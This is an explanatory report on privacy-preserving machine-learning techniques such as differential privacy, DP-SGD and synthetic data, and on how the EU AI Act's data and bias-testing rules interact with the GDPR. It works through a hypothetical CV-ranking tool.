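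For a count, the usual method is to add a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. Moving this curve by one changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the limit the definition sets. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε. At ε = 1 that is about 1.4, so the developer's 130 might come out as 129 or 132. At ε = 0.1 it is about 14, so the 130 might come out as 115 or 140.

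The scale of 1/ε assumes that each person adds at most one to the total. If the developer counts applications and an applicant may have applied to up to five client firms, one person can change the total by up to five. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis on differential privacy, explains that the noise must then be five times larger, which gives a standard deviation of about 7 at ε = 1.

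Budgets also add up, so two separate counts at ε = 1 use a total of ε = 2. If the developer answered the same question 100 times at ε = 1, with fresh noise each time, the total would reach ε = 100, and anyone could average the answers to get the true count to within a fraction of one person.

### What a given ε means for one person

An attacker's suspicion gives the clearest reading of ε. Suppose that the attacker knows every record except one, and wonders whether a certain person is in the data. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the result equal the odds before, multiplied by how much likelier that result is if the person is in the data. Differential privacy caps this multiplier at e^ε, as *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* shows. (This holds exactly when δ is zero.) 

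If the attacker starts at 50%, the odds are 1 to 1. At ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of about 73%. At ε = 8, they can rise to at most 2,981 to 1, or about 99.97%.

| ε | Odds can grow by a factor of | Highest certainty, starting at 50% | Highest certainty, starting at 10% | Standard deviation of a noisy count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% | 14 |
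| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% | 0.7 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 0.2 |

These are upper bounds, and a real attacker will usually end up well below them because they do not know everyone else's records. But a company that relies only on the mathematical guarantee at ε = 8 has promised very little. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets an acceptable value for ε.

Differential privacy has two other limits, whatever the value of ε. It protects only the result, so the developer still has to secure the job applications it stores. It is also designed to hide individuals while preserving general patterns. If the old hiring records show that firms rarely hired people with long career gaps, a differentially private model can learn this and give a lower score to a new applicant with such a gap, even one who was never in the data.

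### Training a model with differential privacy

Noise added to a finished model would have to be so large that it ruined the model, because nobody can easily calculate how far one record influenced millions of parameters. Abadi and colleagues therefore limit the influence of each record during training. Their method, DP-SGD, repeats these steps thousands of times:

1. Pick a random sample of the training records.
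2. Compute the gradient separately for each record in the sample.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, scale it down to C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to a tenth, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and divide by the sample size.
5. Adjust the model by a small step in the direction that reduces the error.
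6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, which gives the ε for the whole training run.

Clipping limits the size of each record's gradient, because otherwise one unusual record could produce a gradient large enough to be detectable despite any fixed amount of noise.

The total ε for a training run depends on the method used to add up the privacy loss from each step. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a run with 10,000 steps, a 1% sample of the data at each step and δ of one in 100,000. The best earlier method gives ε ≈ 9.34, and theirs gives ε ≈ 1.26. The training and the noise are identical, yet (leaving δ aside) an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a person's data was used could become 99.99% sure according to the first figure, but only about 78% sure according to the second. A reported ε is therefore a proven upper limit on the privacy loss, and two companies'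 figures are comparable only if both companies calculated them in similar ways.

Once training ends, the guarantee covers the model's parameters and anything later done with them, because further processing cannot weaken it. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* calls this property post-processing. The guarantee therefore holds even if an employer installs the ranking tool on its own machines and takes the model apart. If the developer keeps the model on its own server, outsiders see only scores. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that DP-SGD guards against someone who holds a language model's parameters, while users of a deployed model see only its outputs. A developer that shares only outputs may be using more protection than it needs.

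### What private training costs

The best public evidence comes from VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained entirely with DP-SGD. Google's report on the model, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 with δ of about one in nine billion. The model scored 11.24 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 39.75 for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of the same size. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a text, it scored 39.09 against 61.04. The gap was small on SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, at 46.16 against 49.28. According to the report, VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier.

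Private training also takes very large batches. Each step adds the same amount of noise however many records are in the batch, so a larger batch dilutes it. VaultGemma used about 518,000 text sequences per step for 100,000 steps, on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. That is about 53 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion. Google shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make the batch size feasible.

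The guarantee applies to one such sequence, but one person's details can appear in several. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training mixture, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For someone whose details were in a document that appeared seven times, the worst-case ε is about 14 instead of 2. The developer of the ranking tool would have the same problem with people who applied to several client firms, and would have to set its limits per applicant rather than per application.

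Private training also reduces factual accuracy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models write encyclopedia articles and checking each claim against the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3 1B's. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, scored 39.1%, although the articles did not exist when OpenAI trained it and were probably in VaultGemma's training data. Other differences between the models may explain some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, but Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma, scored 50.3%.

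A second experiment shows why. Ramesh and colleagues invented facts about fictional places and trained a small model on them, repeating some facts more often than others. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, not even one that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Differential privacy blocks rare facts whether they are private or harmless.

A tool that ranks applicants depends more on broad patterns than on isolated facts, so it would probably lose less accuracy than a language model. But the loss would be greater for small groups. Noise with a standard deviation of 14 hardly matters to a count of 2,000 but badly distorts a count of 20. Similarly, the tool could become less accurate for applicants from small groups, such as those with an unusual foreign qualification. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) warns against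 using a privacy guarantee to justify a deployment without further review, because the guarantee does not address fairness or representativeness.

NIST, the US standards agency, calls differential privacy relatively mature but says that a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. In response, Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote the agency's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. NIST says buyers should learn to question claims such as a vendor's promise that re-identification will be impossible.

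### Synthetic data

A company can release invented records instead of real ones. It trains a model, the generator, on the real data until the generator can produce records with similar statistics, then draws as many as it needs. The developer could use this method to give a testing firm 50,000 realistic CVs, none of which belongs to a real person.

Artificial data can expose real people because the generator is a trained model and may have memorised some of its training data. If only one real applicant went from nursing to forestry to a sawmill, and an artificial CV has the same career, the invented name on it doesn't protect that applicant. A common check measures whether the artificial records are noticeably closer to the real training records than to other real records that the generator never saw. If they are, the generator has been copying. But this check averages over thousands of records,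 so it can miss leaks about a few unusual people. A stricter test trains the generator with and without one person's record, then checks whether an attacker can tell from the artificial data which version produced it.

Text from a language model is also synthetic data, and Google tested whether VaultGemma copies its training data. The team gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50, allowing small differences. Earlier Gemma models, trained without differential privacy, reproduced a measurable share of the passages. The team detected no such copying by VaultGemma. The test covers only near-verbatim copying, so it would miss facts from the training data that a model restated in other words.

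A guarantee of this kind also covers the generator's output, whether text, tables or images, because post-processing does not weaken it. Without the guarantee, a generator that reproduces rare cases faithfully exposes the people behind them, while one that smooths those cases away produces data of little use for checking how the ranking tool treats such people.

Differential privacy makes generated text less reliable. Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J to write encyclopedia articles from their titles, a setup close to one that earlier researchers had proposed for producing private synthetic text. On science topics, 56.1% of the model's claims were accurate without differential privacy and 53.6% at ε = 16. On AI topics that were new to the model, accuracy was 37.7% without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, which is slightly below the 32.9% the model scored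 before any fine-tuning. The gap was wider when people checked a sample of the better articles on AI topics. They found support in the source article for 54% of the claims without differential privacy and 32% with it. These errors may not matter for software tests that only need plausible-looking CVs, but they make the text a poor basis for training a model that has to be right about people.

Synthetic data also cannot replace real data when a system is in use. *Regulating AI by Design* points out that a system that generates profiles necessarily involves personal data, and the ranking tool has to read an applicant's real CV to score it.

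### Combining the techniques

A careful developer of the ranking tool would need to combine several of these techniques. The client firms could pseudonymise their applications and train the model by federated learning, with secure aggregation to hide each firm's updates and differential privacy to limit what the shared model retains. The developer could process new CVs in an enclave. But each layer makes the system harder to inspect. *Regulating AI by Design* warns that confidentiality can conflict with people's right to information about how a system treats them. A developer that can't read the applications can't tell a rejected applicant much about the data behind the model.

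| Technique | What it protects | What it leaves open | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymisation | Direct identifiers in stored records | Recognition from the rest of the record; theft of the key | Low | Routine |
| Federated learning | Raw records, which stay with their holders | Updates that reveal records; what the final model memorises | Repeated communication; developer cannot inspect the data | In commercial use |
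| Secure aggregation | Each participant's update | The sum; collusion; a server that rigs the model; the final model | Extra messages; handling of dropouts | In use with federated learning |
| Secure multi-party computation | Inputs during the computation | The output; parties that pool their shares | Heavy network traffic | Practical for small, specific tasks |
| Homomorphic encryption | Inputs during the computation, on one server | The output; whether the server did the right calculation | Very heavy computation | Not ready for widespread use |
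| Trusted execution environment | Inputs, from the machine's owner and operator | The output; hardware attacks; flaws in the approved program | Low to moderate; special hardware | Available from large cloud providers |
| Synthetic data | Real records, by replacing them | Whatever the generator memorised, especially about unusual people | Training a generator; loss of rare cases and accuracy | Widely available, but without an agreed leakage test |
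| Differential privacy | Each record's influence on the result | Stored data; general patterns; people with many records, if the limit is per record | Lower accuracy, most of all for rare facts and small groups; very large batches | Relatively mature, but short of standards |

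## What does the Act require of the data behind a high-risk system?

Each technique in the previous section removes, hides or blurs something in the data. A provider of a high-risk system has less freedom to do that than other companies, because Article 10 of the AI Act will require data good enough for the system's purpose. The GDPR already requires the provider to use no more personal data than it needs. The developer of the ranking tool therefore needs a dataset that satisfies both laws.

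### Article 10, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires providers of high-risk systems that involve training a model to develop them with training, validation and testing data that meet the criteria in the later paragraphs. Providers use training data to fit the model's parameters and validation data to choose settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the model's size. They use testing data to measure performance independently before the system goes on sale.

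Paragraph 2 requires data governance practices that suit the system's purpose. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, these practices cover eight points:

- (a) design choices, such as training on past hiring decisions instead of later job performance;
- (b) how the provider collected the data, where they came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection;
- (c) preparation, such as labelling, cleaning, updating and combining records;
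- (d) assumptions about what the data measure and represent;
- (e) whether enough suitable data are available;
- (f) possible biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination;
- (g) measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases;
- (h) gaps and shortcomings that stand in the way of compliance, and how to fix them.

Point (b) overlaps most with the GDPR. The client firms collected their old applications to fill vacancies, not to train software. Recording that purpose doesn't make the reuse lawful, but it gives the developer a document that shows the problem, which an authority can ask to see.

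Point (d) matters more than it may seem, because the label "hired" records what recruiters decided, not who would have done the job well. If the firms tended to pass over applicants above 50, the model would learn to do the same even if every label were correct.

Paragraph 3 requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, all in view of the intended purpose. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such qualifications, so, read literally, it would have made a single wrong date in a CV a breach. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom deployers will use the system. For the ranking tool, these are the applicants for the vacancies in question, rather than the general population or the people the client firms hired.

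The provider defines the system's intended purpose in its instructions and sales material, so it has some control over how much data the system needs. A tool sold only for hiring nurses in Austria needs no lorry drivers' CVs. Limiting the product in this way may well do more for privacy than any technique applied to the data afterwards.

The Act gives no figure for "sufficiently representative", and the European standard that should help is still missing. Adding noise or removing details makes data less exact and less complete, but under recital 67 the requirements that data be complete and free of errors should not affect the use of privacy-preserving techniques in development and testing. The recital doesn't extend this to representativeness, so a developer can't rely on it if added noise obscures a small group of applicants.

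Article 10(4) requires the data to reflect the place and setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. In German schools 1 is the best grade, and in Polish schools it is the worst. A tool trained only on German CVs could therefore rank applicants with the best Polish grades last.

Paragraph 5, on sensitive data, is now Article 4a, which the next section covers.

If a system does not involve training a model, paragraph 6 applies the criteria only to its testing data. Suppose specialists encoded which qualifications satisfy which job requirements, and the software drew inferences from that knowledge to rank applicants. The developer would have no training data but would still need sound and representative CVs to test the tool.

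The Act is less clear about a developer that trains nothing itself and instead instructs a general-purpose language model to rank CVs. Read literally, paragraph 1 probably covers this system because somebody trained the model, which would make the developer responsible for data it has never seen. A more workable reading is that the criteria cover only the developer's own datasets, and the words "whenever such data sets are used" give this some support. Either way, Article 25(4) requires the provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The developer should at least treat its testing data as fully covered.

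### Risk, records and attacks

Under Article 9, the provider must identify and reduce risks for as long as the AI system exists. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, take account of what it learns once the system is on the market, and make sure any remaining risk is acceptable.

The provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it set beforehand. For example, it could set a limit of 55% on how often an attacker correctly guesses whether a person's data was used in training, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the test shows 60%, the provider has to improve the model and cannot simply raise the limit. Averages can miss leaks about unusual people, so the provider should also set a separate limit for unusual CVs.

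Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider how the Act's requirements for high-risk systems affect each other. For example, noise that protects against leaks can make the system less accurate for small groups, so the provider has to weigh protection against accuracy. This provision covers only the Act's own requirements, so it doesn't allow the provider to trade data minimisation under the GDPR against accuracy.

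Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, to keep it up to date, and to include at least the elements listed in Annex IV. For data, these include:

- a general description of the training datasets, with their provenance, scope and main characteristics;
- how the provider obtained and selected the data;
- how it labelled and cleaned them;
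- the validation and testing data, the metrics, and dated and signed test reports;
- the cybersecurity measures.

The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 18's list of records to keep doesn't include the datasets themselves, so the provider can't cite it as a reason to store a million CVs until 2037. The provider should also keep personal data out of the documentation. A table showing that one applicant moved from nursing to forestry can identify that person, so the provider should merge small counts or add noise to them.

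Article 15(5) requires protection, where appropriate, against several kinds of attack. These include the confidentiality attacks described in an earlier section and data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data. For example, a company that sells a training certificate of little value could get a client firm's recruiter to add 300 invented applications from certificate holders, all marked as hired. A model trained on these records would learn to favour the certificate, and the company's sales would go up.

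Some privacy measures make poisoning harder to catch. With federated learning and secure aggregation, the developer sees neither the invented applications nor the update they produced. Differential privacy gives a little protection against poisoning because it limits the influence of each record, but 300 records together can still have an effect. A developer that chooses federated learning should have the client firms check for duplicates and implausible records before each training run.

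The ranking tool can also bias its own training data without any attacker. Recruiters mostly interview the people it ranks highly, so mostly those people can appear as "hired" in the next batch of training data. Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to reduce the risk of such feedback loops as far as possible. A developer that retrains the tool only from time to time faces the same problem and would have to address it under Article 10(2).

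### Does representative data conflict with data minimisation?

The developer needs enough CVs from older applicants, people with foreign qualifications and people returning from parental leave to check that the tool works for each group. It also needs to know who belongs to which group. So it seems to need data from more people and more facts about each of them, while the GDPR limits both.

Business groups see a real conflict here. CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, says in *Recommendations on GDPR and AI* (2025) that several core GDPR principles pose challenges for AI, so it asks for the minimisation principle to be applied according to context. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2025) is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, funded partly by more than 85 member companies. It argues that strict limits on personal data "can conflict with what is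 required to build effective AI systems", and that Article 10(3) may make large, diverse and detailed datasets necessary. Fazlioglu has no such stake, but also finds tension and even inconsistency between the two laws in some cases.

The reply is that necessity depends on the purpose. Four officials from the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein argue this in the "Bridge Blueprint", a discussion paper. They opened a draft for comments until 15 November 2025, according to HmbBfDI's *Eine Brücke zwischen DSGVO und KI-VO* (2025), the Hamburg authority's announcement. The argument goes roughly like this:

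1. Data minimisation isn't a general order to use less data. It limits processing to what a specific purpose requires.
2. The AI Act helps to define that purpose for AI, namely a system that is fair, sufficiently accurate and secure, and that does not discriminate unlawfully.
3. Processing large datasets to prevent discriminatory results therefore doesn't breach the principle, if it serves a duty to protect the people concerned.

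In answer to the objection that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, the officials say this means that the GDPR continues to apply, not that authorities must interpret it in isolation. They also argue that minimisation and accuracy can create a duty to process personal data where fairness requires it. The German Federal Bar (BRAK), in its *Stellungnahme Nr. 55/2025 zum Bridge Blueprint* (2025), broadly welcomes the officials' paper but notes that the paper is not binding and suggests that lawmakers endorse its principles.

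The GDPR's wording supports the core of this reply. Article 5 requires data to be adequate as well as limited to what is necessary, so a dataset can be too small for its purpose. The claim about a duty to process data seems weaker, because the GDPR's accuracy principle concerns whether the data about a person are correct, and the officials extend it to whether a system works well. Their paper also focuses on using AI systems. CIPL goes a step further by applying its reasoning to training data, although the reasoning in points 1 to 3 does not obviously depend on whether a system is being trained or used.

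A controller may be able to choose a purpose that justifies using almost any data. If the purpose is "the most accurate ranking possible", every extra CV is necessary. But Article 10(3) of the AI Act requires data that are sufficiently representative, not the best data imaginable. Hansson (2025), in a master's thesis at Lund University, suggests that the demand for complete data could mark the outer limit of what is necessary, and says that the EU's Court of Justice needs to settle the question. This reading would make the GDPR and the AI Act compatible, but the limit would then depend on the meaning of "complete".

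Regulators have enforced a limit. CIPL describes a pharmaceutical company that wanted the records of all active patients at the medical centres in a prostate cancer research project. Most of the patients didn't have the disease, and the CNIL, the French data protection authority, refused the request. By the same logic, the developer of the ranking tool shouldn't take a client firm's applications for jobs where the tool will never be used.

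CIPL's five-step test is a reasonable way to find the limit in practice. The company defines the purpose and how it will measure success, considers less intrusive alternatives, shows that it needs the chosen amount of data, limits retention, and makes someone responsible for reviewing these decisions. The third step requires an experiment. Suppose the developer trains the same model on 100,000 applications and then on 200,000, and its agreement with a panel of recruiters rises from 78.0% to 78.3%. For applicants with foreign qualifications, who make up 3% of the total, agreement rises from 61% to 70%. This group accounts for 0.27 points of the 0.3-point overall gain (3% of 9 points). So the developer needs roughly 3,000 of the extra 100,000 CVs, and it can ask the client firms to select and send only those.

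Testing works in a similar way. With 400 people from a group, the developer can estimate a rate, such as how many of them the tool puts in the top half, to within about five percentage points. If applicants over 60 make up 2% of the total, a random sample would have to contain 20,000 CVs to include 400 of them. Sampling 400 older and 400 younger applicants separately takes only 800. Article 10(3) allows this because a combination of datasets can meet the criteria, so not every dataset has to mirror the applicant population. The developer processes data on far fewer people this way, but it has to know their ages to draw the sample.

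Some conflict remains, mostly over retention. CIPL argues that data which look unnecessary today may later turn out to be essential for accuracy or for correcting bias, and that rigid deletion could do harm. In CIPL's own table of regulators' positions, the UK's data protection authority says a company shouldn't process data just because they might be useful one day. For CVs, the second view seems right to me as a default. The developer can keep a small pseudonymised test set, which it needs to check each new version, and delete most of the training data once the model is finished and the documentation is complete.

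### The ranking tool, field by field

The developer has to make these decisions for each field in an application. The table shows one defensible set of choices.

| Field | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name, photograph, phone number | Drop | Says nothing about suitability; names and photographs hint at sex and ethnic origin |
| Email address | Pseudonymise with a keyed code | Keeps one person's applications out of both training and testing data; allows erasure on request |
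| Street address | Drop, or coarsen to a region | Postcodes can stand in for income or ethnic origin |
| Date of birth, sex | Remove from the model's input; keep age band and sex in a separate file for testing | Needed to check for bias, not to rank |
| Work history | Keep occupation, tasks and length of each job; replace the employer's name with sector and size | The most useful part, and the most identifying |
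| Education | Keep level, subject and country; drop school and year | The year gives away the applicant's age |
| Career gaps | Drop the stated reason; keep the length only if tests show that it helps | Reasons often concern health or family |
| Free text | Extract job skills and delete the rest | May reveal religion, illness or union membership |
| Hiring decision | Keep | The model learns to predict it |
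| Client firm | Replace with a code | Needed to spot a firm with unusual or manipulated data |

Age and sex aren't special categories of data, so the developer needs only an ordinary legal ground under the GDPR to test for bias with them. Ethnic origin and disability are special categories, and the next section covers the conditions for using them. CIPL uses hiring as an example of where a company may have to train on race and gender to avoid bias. I'd be careful with that example, because a developer can test a model's results by group without giving the model that information, and a tool that uses ethnic origin to rank people risks a discrimination claim.

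Other fields can still reveal information that was in a removed field. Twenty-five years of work experience gives a good idea of someone's age, and a stay-at-home period in their work history may reveal that they are a parent. The developer should check whether it can predict age or sex from the remaining fields, and whether the ranking differs between groups. Even after these changes, the nurse who became a forester is still recognisable, so the dataset remains personal data.

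For each choice, the developer should record the alternatives it tried and the effect on accuracy. An entry might read: "Employer names replaced by sector and size. Agreement with recruiters fell from 78.6% to 78.3%. Accepted because names made many CVs identifiable." Three sentences like these serve both laws, as part of the technical documentation under the AI Act and as evidence of minimisation under the GDPR. The file should also state:

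- which client firms supplied applications, from which years and for which vacancies;
- what the firms told applicants about the use of their data;
- which groups the developer compared, how many people each contained, and what it did about the small ones;
- known gaps, such as having almost no applicants from southern Europe;
- when it will delete each dataset, and who checks that it does.

If the developer uses federated learning, it can't inspect the applications to fill in this file. Each client firm would have to run the same checks on its own servers and return only totals, which secure aggregation can combine. This would take more work, and the developer would have to trust the firms' results.

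### What a provider can do now

Article 10 will not apply to the ranking tool before December 2027, and perhaps never to a version already on sale by then. Waiting would still be unwise, because the GDPR's minimisation, accuracy and accountability principles apply today and already justify most of the file above. Documenting the data's origin is the most urgent part, because a client firm can easily find the privacy notice it gave applicants last year, but perhaps not the one from 2019.

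Providers can also start bias testing now. Recital 9 of the European Union's amending regulation confirms that they may use the permission for sensitive data to prepare for the high-risk rules before those rules apply. Without that clarification, a provider could have been unable to test lawfully until the rules applied, when it would already have to show that it had tested.

Small and medium-sized enterprises, and now also slightly larger "small mid-caps", may supply the Annex IV documentation on a simplified form that the Commission has to draw up. The requirements for the data are unchanged, so a start-up that sells a ranking tool needs data as representative as a large company's.

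Developers can already use the EDPS guidance on AI risks for technical choices, although it is written for EU institutions. The EDPB draft on web scraping concerns a different source of data, but several of its recommendations work equally well for job applications. The developer can make an inventory of the data before collecting them, filter out whole categories at the source, date each record and validate the records before training. Dates are especially useful for a ranking tool, because a CV from 2019 describes someone who has probably changed jobs since.

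## When does the AI Act itself permit the use of personal data?

The developer needs special categories of data to test whether its tool disadvantages applicants because of their ethnic origin, disability or religion. The GDPR normally bans it from processing such data, but Article 4a of the AI Act makes these tests possible. This is one of two permissions that Article 2(7) singles out. The other, Article 59, covers the reuse of previously collected data in a regulatory sandbox.

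### Why the GDPR stood in the way

Article 9 GDPR lists ten exceptions to its ban on processing sensitive data, and none mentions testing software for discrimination. The list includes explicit consent but not legitimate interest, on which companies base much of their other processing. Job applicants may feel they can't refuse consent, however, and those who do refuse may differ from those who agree. So a company that wanted to know whether its tool ranked disabled applicants lower often had no clear lawful way to find out.

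Article 9(2)(g) GDPR allows an exception to the ban on processing special categories of personal data where the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, on the basis of EU or national law. A company therefore can't rely on its own claim that its bias test serves the public. The law must be proportionate, respect the essence of the right to data protection and contain specific safeguards. Recital 9 of the EU's amending regulation recognises bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest, and Article 4a of the AI Act is the EU law that Article 9(2)(g) requires.

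Article 4a lifts only the ban in Article 9 GDPR, so the company still needs one of the ordinary legal grounds in Article 6 GDPR. From December 2027, the developer could probably rely on its legal duty to examine its data for bias. An employer that only uses the tool has no such duty and would more likely rely on a legitimate interest. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) adds that every other GDPR condition continues to apply, so the company must tell applicants what it does with their data and why.

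### The six conditions

The processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Detecting bias means comparing the tool's results between groups. Correcting it may require using the same data again, for instance to give more weight in training to applications from a disadvantaged group.

The company must also meet all six conditions in Article 4a(1):

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
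- (b) Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures protect them, including pseudonymisation. A written policy against reuse is not enough. The developer could keep ethnic origin in a separate database that runs only the bias test and returns only totals, so that no engineer can copy the data into the training set.
- (c) Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the company documents that access.
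- (d) No "other parties" receive the data or gain access to them.
- (e) The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- (f) The company's GDPR records of processing explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do. The GDPR spares many firms with fewer than 250 employees from keeping these records, but not when they process special categories.

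Condition (e) fits badly with how developers maintain software. Retraining the tool can bring back a bias that the developer had removed, and providers of high-risk systems will have to manage such risks for as long as the system exists. But the developer must delete the ethnic data after the first successful correction, so it has to collect new data for the next version. A longer retention period wouldn't help, because the data must be deleted at correction or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first. If the first test finds no bias, condition (e) requires deletion only at the end of the retention period, although the GDPR's storage limitation principle would still require deletion once the test has served its purpose.

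### Deployers and other systems

Until July 2026 the permission covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a(2) now extends it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They must meet the same six conditions, and the bias they are looking for must also be likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The quoted words describe feedback loops like the ranking tool's.

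Including deployers makes sense because they can introduce bias into a tool that passed all the developer's tests. An employer might, for example, add a filter that removes anyone with a gap in employment. Systems outside the high-risk list can also do harm. Recital 9 gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences. Another example might be speech recognition that works less well for people with a speech impairment, a problem its developer can hardly check for without health data.

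Paragraph 2 ends by stating that it creates no obligation to look for bias. From December 2027, Article 10(2) will require providers of high-risk systems to do so, but testing is optional for everyone else. Companies without that duty have a rather weak incentive to test. An employer that finds a gap, for example, has produced evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court.

### How "strictly" went missing and came back

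The old Article 10(5) already required strict necessity. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which led to the 2026 amending regulation, moved the rule to a new Article 4a and weakened the test. Providers of high-risk systems would have needed to show only that the processing was "necessary", and everyone else that it was "necessary and proportionate". The Commission published no impact assessment, arguing that its amendments were technical and left no policy options to compare. That argument is hard to accept for Article 4a, which extended permission to hold data on people's religion or health from a limited group of companies to potentially anyone who uses AI at work.

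The EDPB and EDPS responded in January 2026. They supported the extension in principle, for two reasons. Undetected bias may do wider harm than the processing needed to find it, and no list of high-risk systems can ever be complete. But they asked for four changes:

1. Restore strict necessity for everyone.
2. Limit the permission outside high-risk systems to cases where the possible harm is serious enough to justify it.
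3. Give examples of such systems in a recital, since the Commission had provided none.
4. Clarify the sentence that paragraph 1 "may apply" to other companies, which left it unclear whether they had a permission, a duty or neither.

On 13 March, the Council adopted a negotiating position that reflected some of these concerns, and Parliament followed on 26 March (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, 2026). The Brussels Times reported that the deal would restore strict necessity (*EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*), and the final text did so in both paragraphs.

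| | Article 10(5), 2024 | Commission proposal, 2025 | Article 4a, in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | Strictly necessary | Necessary | Strictly necessary |
| All other providers and deployers | No permission | Necessary and proportionate | Strictly necessary |
| Duty to test for those others | None | Unclear | Expressly none |

The EDPB and EDPS also got their example (the permit-scoring tool) and a clearer paragraph 2. They got less on how serious the bias must be. It must be likely to have a negative impact on fundamental rights, but the article sets no minimum severity for that impact, and nearly any unequal treatment affects the right to non-discrimination.

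Restoring "strictly" probably changes less than the argument over it suggests. The Commission's draft already contained condition (a), so even under the weaker test a company could not have used sensitive data where other data would do. The word matters more for how much sensitive data a company may use. In a 2023 case about Bulgarian police records, the Court of Justice held that "strictly necessary" in the EU's law-enforcement directive requires a particularly rigorous assessment of necessity. A company that meets condition (a) must therefore still justify how many people it asks, which characteristics it asks about, and how long it keeps the answers.

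### How many applicants does a bias test need?

Suppose the tool puts 30% of majority applicants on the shortlist and 24% of applicants from an ethnic minority. That is a selection rate four fifths as high, which is the rule of thumb that US agencies use as a warning sign in hiring. In a small sample, a gap of this size can easily arise by chance. The developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no real gap, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap if there is one (the test's "power"). The number of applicants it needs in each group is then

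n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 855.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle bracket measures how much results vary by chance, and the last bracket is the gap. Because the gap is squared, halving it to three points roughly quadruples the number of applicants.

If the minority makes up 5% of applicants, the developer has to ask roughly 17,100 people their ethnic origin to find 855 members of it. This seems a lot for a provision that permits processing only "exceptionally".

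The developer can halve the number of applicants it must ask by comparing everyone in the pool instead of two groups of equal size. The pool contains many more majority applicants than an equal-sized comparison needs, and including them all makes the estimate of their selection rate more precise. About 422 minority applicants and 8,000 others then give the same 80% power, so a pool of about 8,440 is enough. The strict necessity test seems to require the design with the smaller pool, although both designs use the same method to look for the same gap.

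Both figures assume that everyone answers. If only half do, the developer has to contact twice as many people, and those who don't answer may have fared differently from those who do.

Paragraph 2 may be of little use to small employers, at least if each acts alone. A firm with 400 applicants a year would have 20 from the minority. The tool would shortlist about five of them at a rate of 24% and six at a rate of 30%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It is hard to argue that a test is strictly necessary for finding a bias if it has almost no chance of finding it.

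### Would other data do?

Condition (a) requires the developer to consider alternatives first. The easiest is to use the ordinary data it already holds. The developer can compare applicants with foreign and domestic qualifications, or with and without career gaps, and correct any unjustified difference. This does not involve ethnic origin as long as the developer does not use those facts to infer anyone's ethnic group.

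The developer could answer part of the question with synthetic data, by generating pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a foreign degree and comparing how the tool treats them. Suppose the CVs with domestic degrees reach the shortlist 31% of the time and the others 19%. That shows how the tool reacts to a foreign degree, but not how much the reaction harms a minority, because that depends on how many of its members have such degrees. If 60% of minority applicants and 10% of majority applicants do, the 12-point difference produces a 6-point gap between the groups (12 × 0.5), which is the gap in our example.

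The two percentages could come from anonymous official statistics, where these exist, so synthetic and anonymised data together might suffice for a known problem like this one. But a developer can't use them to find a problem that nobody has thought of. A synthetic data generator can reproduce an unknown link between ethnic origin and career history only if it was trained on real records that contain both, and the developer doesn't have those records.
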